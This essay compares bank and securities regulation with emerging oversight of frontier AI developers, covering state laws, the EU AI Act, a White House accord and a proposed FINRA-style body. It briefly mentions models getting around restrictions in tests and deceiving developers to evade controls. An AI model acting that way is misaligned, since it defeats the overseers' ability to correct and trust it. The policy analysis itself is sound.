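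Incident reporting rules would transfer fairly well to AI developers. US banks must tell their federal regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. But outsiders can often see a bank's failures, for instance when customers can't log in, whereas perhaps five engineers know when a model gets around its restrictions during a test. A reporting duty at an AI developer would therefore depend more on protecting employees who speak up.

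Internal auditors could check that the tests happened before the release and that the person who approved it had the authority to. In an article about a federal bill on frontier AI in the trade publication Accounting Today, Jim Germer argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as they work and someone truly independent verifies them (*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, 2026). Such records would help an auditor establish what the company did. They would help less in judging whether it ran the right tests, because frontier AI has nothing comparable to the fifteen years of practice under SR 11-7 that auditors can compare a bank with.

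### What banks have at stake

A bank's management listens to its risk managers partly because regulators can act if it doesn't. A company needs a charter to operate as a bank and, in practice, federal insurance to take deposits from the public. Regulators can take both away. AI developers, by contrast, need no licence to train a model.

Regulators also assign teams of examiners to the largest banks all year round. Banks can speak freely to them because the law keeps supervisory findings confidential, and a bank can share documents covered by lawyer-client privilege without losing the privilege against others. A developer that tells an outside evaluator about a dangerous flaw has no such general protection, so it may worry that the information will leak to competitors or be used against it in a lawsuit.

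Capital requirements make weak controls expensive before anything goes wrong. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and supervisors can require a larger share from a badly run bank. A regulator could in principle impose a similar requirement on AI developers, but it would have to estimate the size of a loss that has never happened. The same difficulty keeps private insurers from covering the most extreme AI risks.

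These powers don't guarantee that supervision works. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings from its examiners when it failed in March 2023. They had found many of the problems but didn't force the bank to fix them in time. A new AI regulator with less access and no licence to withdraw would probably find it even harder to make companies act.

### What the law asks of frontier developers

Three US states and the EU have adopted laws aimed at the developers themselves.

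| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Closest financial parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Section 404(a), where management reports on itself |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Registration with a financial regulator |
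| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Section 404(b), the outside auditor's attestation |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | For the most capable models: test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Withdrawal of a licence, since the Commission can order a model off the market |

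California and New York place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law addresses the mismatch between bank rules and frontier AI by requiring a large developer's published framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from using models internally. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those internal risks. US bank rules and guidance contain no similar provisions for developers.

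However, the law defines a critical incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A bank's reporting duty, by contrast, can apply to a disruption that hurts nobody.

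The state fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to the same amount for a first violation. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its 2 November securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes. By contrast, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

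Few drafters of frontier AI laws seem to have used financial regulation as their model. The expert report that preceded California's law took its main historical lessons from tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law. But New York placed the office that will oversee the act in the Department of Financial Services, which wrote Part 500, the state's cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers. Both the RAISE Act and Part 500 set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although the deadline was already in the AI bill before legislators gave the department a role. Financial regulation may have more influence later, if the department's staff supervise AI developers as they supervise banks.

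Illinois's audit requirement looks more like financial regulation than anything in the other state laws does. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois's is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement will also test whether there are enough competent auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley caused a shortage for smaller clients when it made listed companies compete for accountants.

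#### Washington's improvised controls

The federal government acted without a statute for frontier AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a de facto licensing system.

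The power to take a model off the market resembles a bank regulator's power to revoke a charter, but the procedures differ. A bank facing the loss of its charter knows the legal grounds, has had a chance to respond to examiners' findings and can contest the decision. Thomas says that informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both AI companies, so a developer preparing its next release can't learn from those cases what it has to do.

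On 29 September the White House and six companies agreed to a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for "robust internal controls", independent audits and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

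The companies have since accepted deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

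Sarbanes-Oxley also centers on internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Neither Duball nor Stan reports anyone crediting the Act, but the resemblance may be deliberate, because Jay Clayton, who chairs the government task force that agreed the dates, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. If so, this is the clearest case so far of financial regulation shaping the rules for frontier AI, and it came from securities law rather than bank supervision.

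The accord copies the structure of Sarbanes-Oxley but lacks most of what makes it work. Each company writes its own standards, and it can hire its auditor a month before those standards exist. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. Under Section 404, auditors use criteria from an outside body, usually COSO, publish an opinion every year, and are inspected by the PCAOB. An audit report that a developer met its own minimum standards may give the public very little information.

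The accord may still influence companies that didn't sign it. In November, the accounting firm EY advised boards to oversee AI more actively (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). Advisers could bring the accord's three-part structure to their ordinary clients, as they did with earlier frameworks.

#### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would supply some of the missing powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

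- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest to a bank charter.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, much like resident bank examiners. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which no bank regulator does. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
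- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is closer to an audit regime. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with support from both parties. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, the president was opposed to federal legislation.

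### A FINRA for AI

Another group of proposals openly takes finance as the model. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokerage firms must join it to trade securities, so more than 3,000 competitors follow the same rules. FINRA examines them and can fine, suspend or expel them. Firms can appeal these penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. The industry funds FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

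In April, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) made the case for an AI version, a single body with binding rules that every frontier developer would have to join. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers to rivals that don't. Thomas cites Anthropic, which gave up a safety guarantee for new models because competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which cut its testing time. If every frontier developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose business by being careful.

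The idea of a Finra-like watchdog for AI spread quickly. Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper, and on 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a version of it. Under his plan, independent technical experts would review models, the industry would fund the body, and the body would develop tests for cyber and biological threats with US national laboratories (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration but had stalled by August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The September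 accord does not include such a body.

Thomas's July article gives the most detailed design. Membership would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations, a level that only a handful of models on the market reach. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and only the board could remove its members. Examiners would review models from their training data through to their use inside the company, including stages that bank rules on deployment miss. Developers would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to approve a safety evaluation. A charge on computing providers would fund the body. At $1 million each, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, less than a sixth of FINRA's budget.

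#### Capture

AI companies might control a self-regulatory organization (SRO) set up to regulate them. Thomas expects it to have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than an ordinary broker. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies ask Congress to let government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and require independent audits. Thomas argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would move some of that influence into a public process in which independent members hold the majority. The supervising agency could also write a rule itself if the SRO failed to act.

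That would help with writing rules, but enforcing them is harder in such a small industry. If FINRA expels one broker, its customers go elsewhere and the market is hardly affected. If an AI body suspended the main model of one of six companies, thousands of businesses would lose a tool they rely on, and both the body and its government supervisor would face great pressure to lift the suspension. Bank regulators have faced this problem with banks that are too big to fail.

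#### Antitrust

Competitors who agree to delay their products risk antitrust lawsuits. A statute creating an AI body could protect them, as existing law protects brokers who cooperate through FINRA. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that is exempt from antitrust liability.

An exemption can also shelter ordinary collusion. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers. Thomas says the scandal led the SEC to require board seats for the public. The AI equivalent might be a testing period long enough to keep a smaller rival off the market. Thomas thinks this danger is limited because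 compliance costs little compared with the billions of dollars in computing that a frontier model requires.

#### Speed and the Constitution

Supporters expect a private body to write rules faster than an agency. *Governing AI Without Agencies* notes that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also argues that a private body would be faster, though the newspaper published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could update its tests in the same way.

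The Cato Institute's commentary doubts that the speed would last. Under the system Congress created in 1934, exchanges governed themselves and the SEC was to hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after gaps appeared in what the exchanges policed, Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and disciplinary decisions. The Constitution also bars Congress from giving private parties coercive power without government supervision. A federal appeals court has concluded, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably can't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviews the case. The more power an AI body had over a release, the more review its decisions would need, and the slower it would become.

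Cato's commentary proposes several smaller bodies instead, each under an agency that knows the subject. The federal cybersecurity agency might supervise one for hacking risks, and the health department one for biological risks. Private experts would write and run the tests, but only government could block a release. That division would ease the constitutional problem. But frontier models are general-purpose, so each model would have to pass through every body, and no existing agency is responsible for the risk of losing control of a model. The commentary proposes leaving such questions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, which would need much of the authority that the plan is meant to spread out.

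#### The record of 2008

Financial regulators failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, which weakens the case for copying their methods. The most relevant part of that record is a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, under which the SEC supervised the parent companies of large investment banks. Firms could leave it if they chose. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both took part, and both collapsed in 2008. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chair, ended the programme that September, saying that events had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work".

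Thomas argues that scandals have made SROs better, and that a dozen developers would be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers, among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide. But the SEC had only five investment banks to watch before the 2008 crisis, which weakens the second argument. Compulsory membership is a better answer to 2008, and it would distinguish an AI SRO from the September accord.

#### Who would supervise it?

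The Bessent plan reportedly chose the SEC as the supervisor. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations (SROs), although Thomas lists similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. The SEC has the most experience with SROs but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help a terrorist. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, which has the expertise but has never been a regulator.

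Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and higher pay, but says that it never has. Bank supervision is a partial counterexample. The OCC is funded by fees on banks, and the federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, separate from the general civil service scale, though their salaries are nowhere near $1 million. There is a long American precedent for a public regulator that collects fees from the firms it supervises and keeps its own examiners inside them, and using that model for AI developers would avoid the constitutional problem of private regulatory power.

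### When the developer is a listed company

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now covers it, as it has covered Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, for years.

A newly listed company normally has until its second annual report to assess its internal controls under Section 404. Anthropic's revenue is far too high for the longer exemption that Congress gave most newly listed companies in 2012, so its auditor would also have to give an opinion on the controls. But if the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal unchanged, the five-year wait could let Anthropic, worth more than $1 trillion, go without an auditor's opinion until about 2031.

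The internal controls required by Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act concern financial reporting. They should catch the error if Anthropic's sales staff recorded next year's revenue this year, because the accounts would be wrong. If engineers skipped a planned safety test to meet a launch date, the accounts would still be right, and a Section 404 auditor would have nothing to report. Sarbanes-Oxley covered Google and Meta throughout their development of frontier models without requiring them to test one.

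Securities law can still affect safety indirectly, because a listed company may not mislead its investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models' autonomous abilities could increase the potential for harm through errors, misalignment or security exploits, according to Duball. If a listed developer tells investors that it tests every model before release but doesn't, shareholders can sue, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who reports the deception. A false public statement about the White House accord could create the same liability, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force at listed companies.

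However, investors can sue only over what matters to investors. If a model's failure would mainly hurt people who own no Anthropic shares and probably wouldn't cost the company much, securities law gives the company little reason to prevent it.
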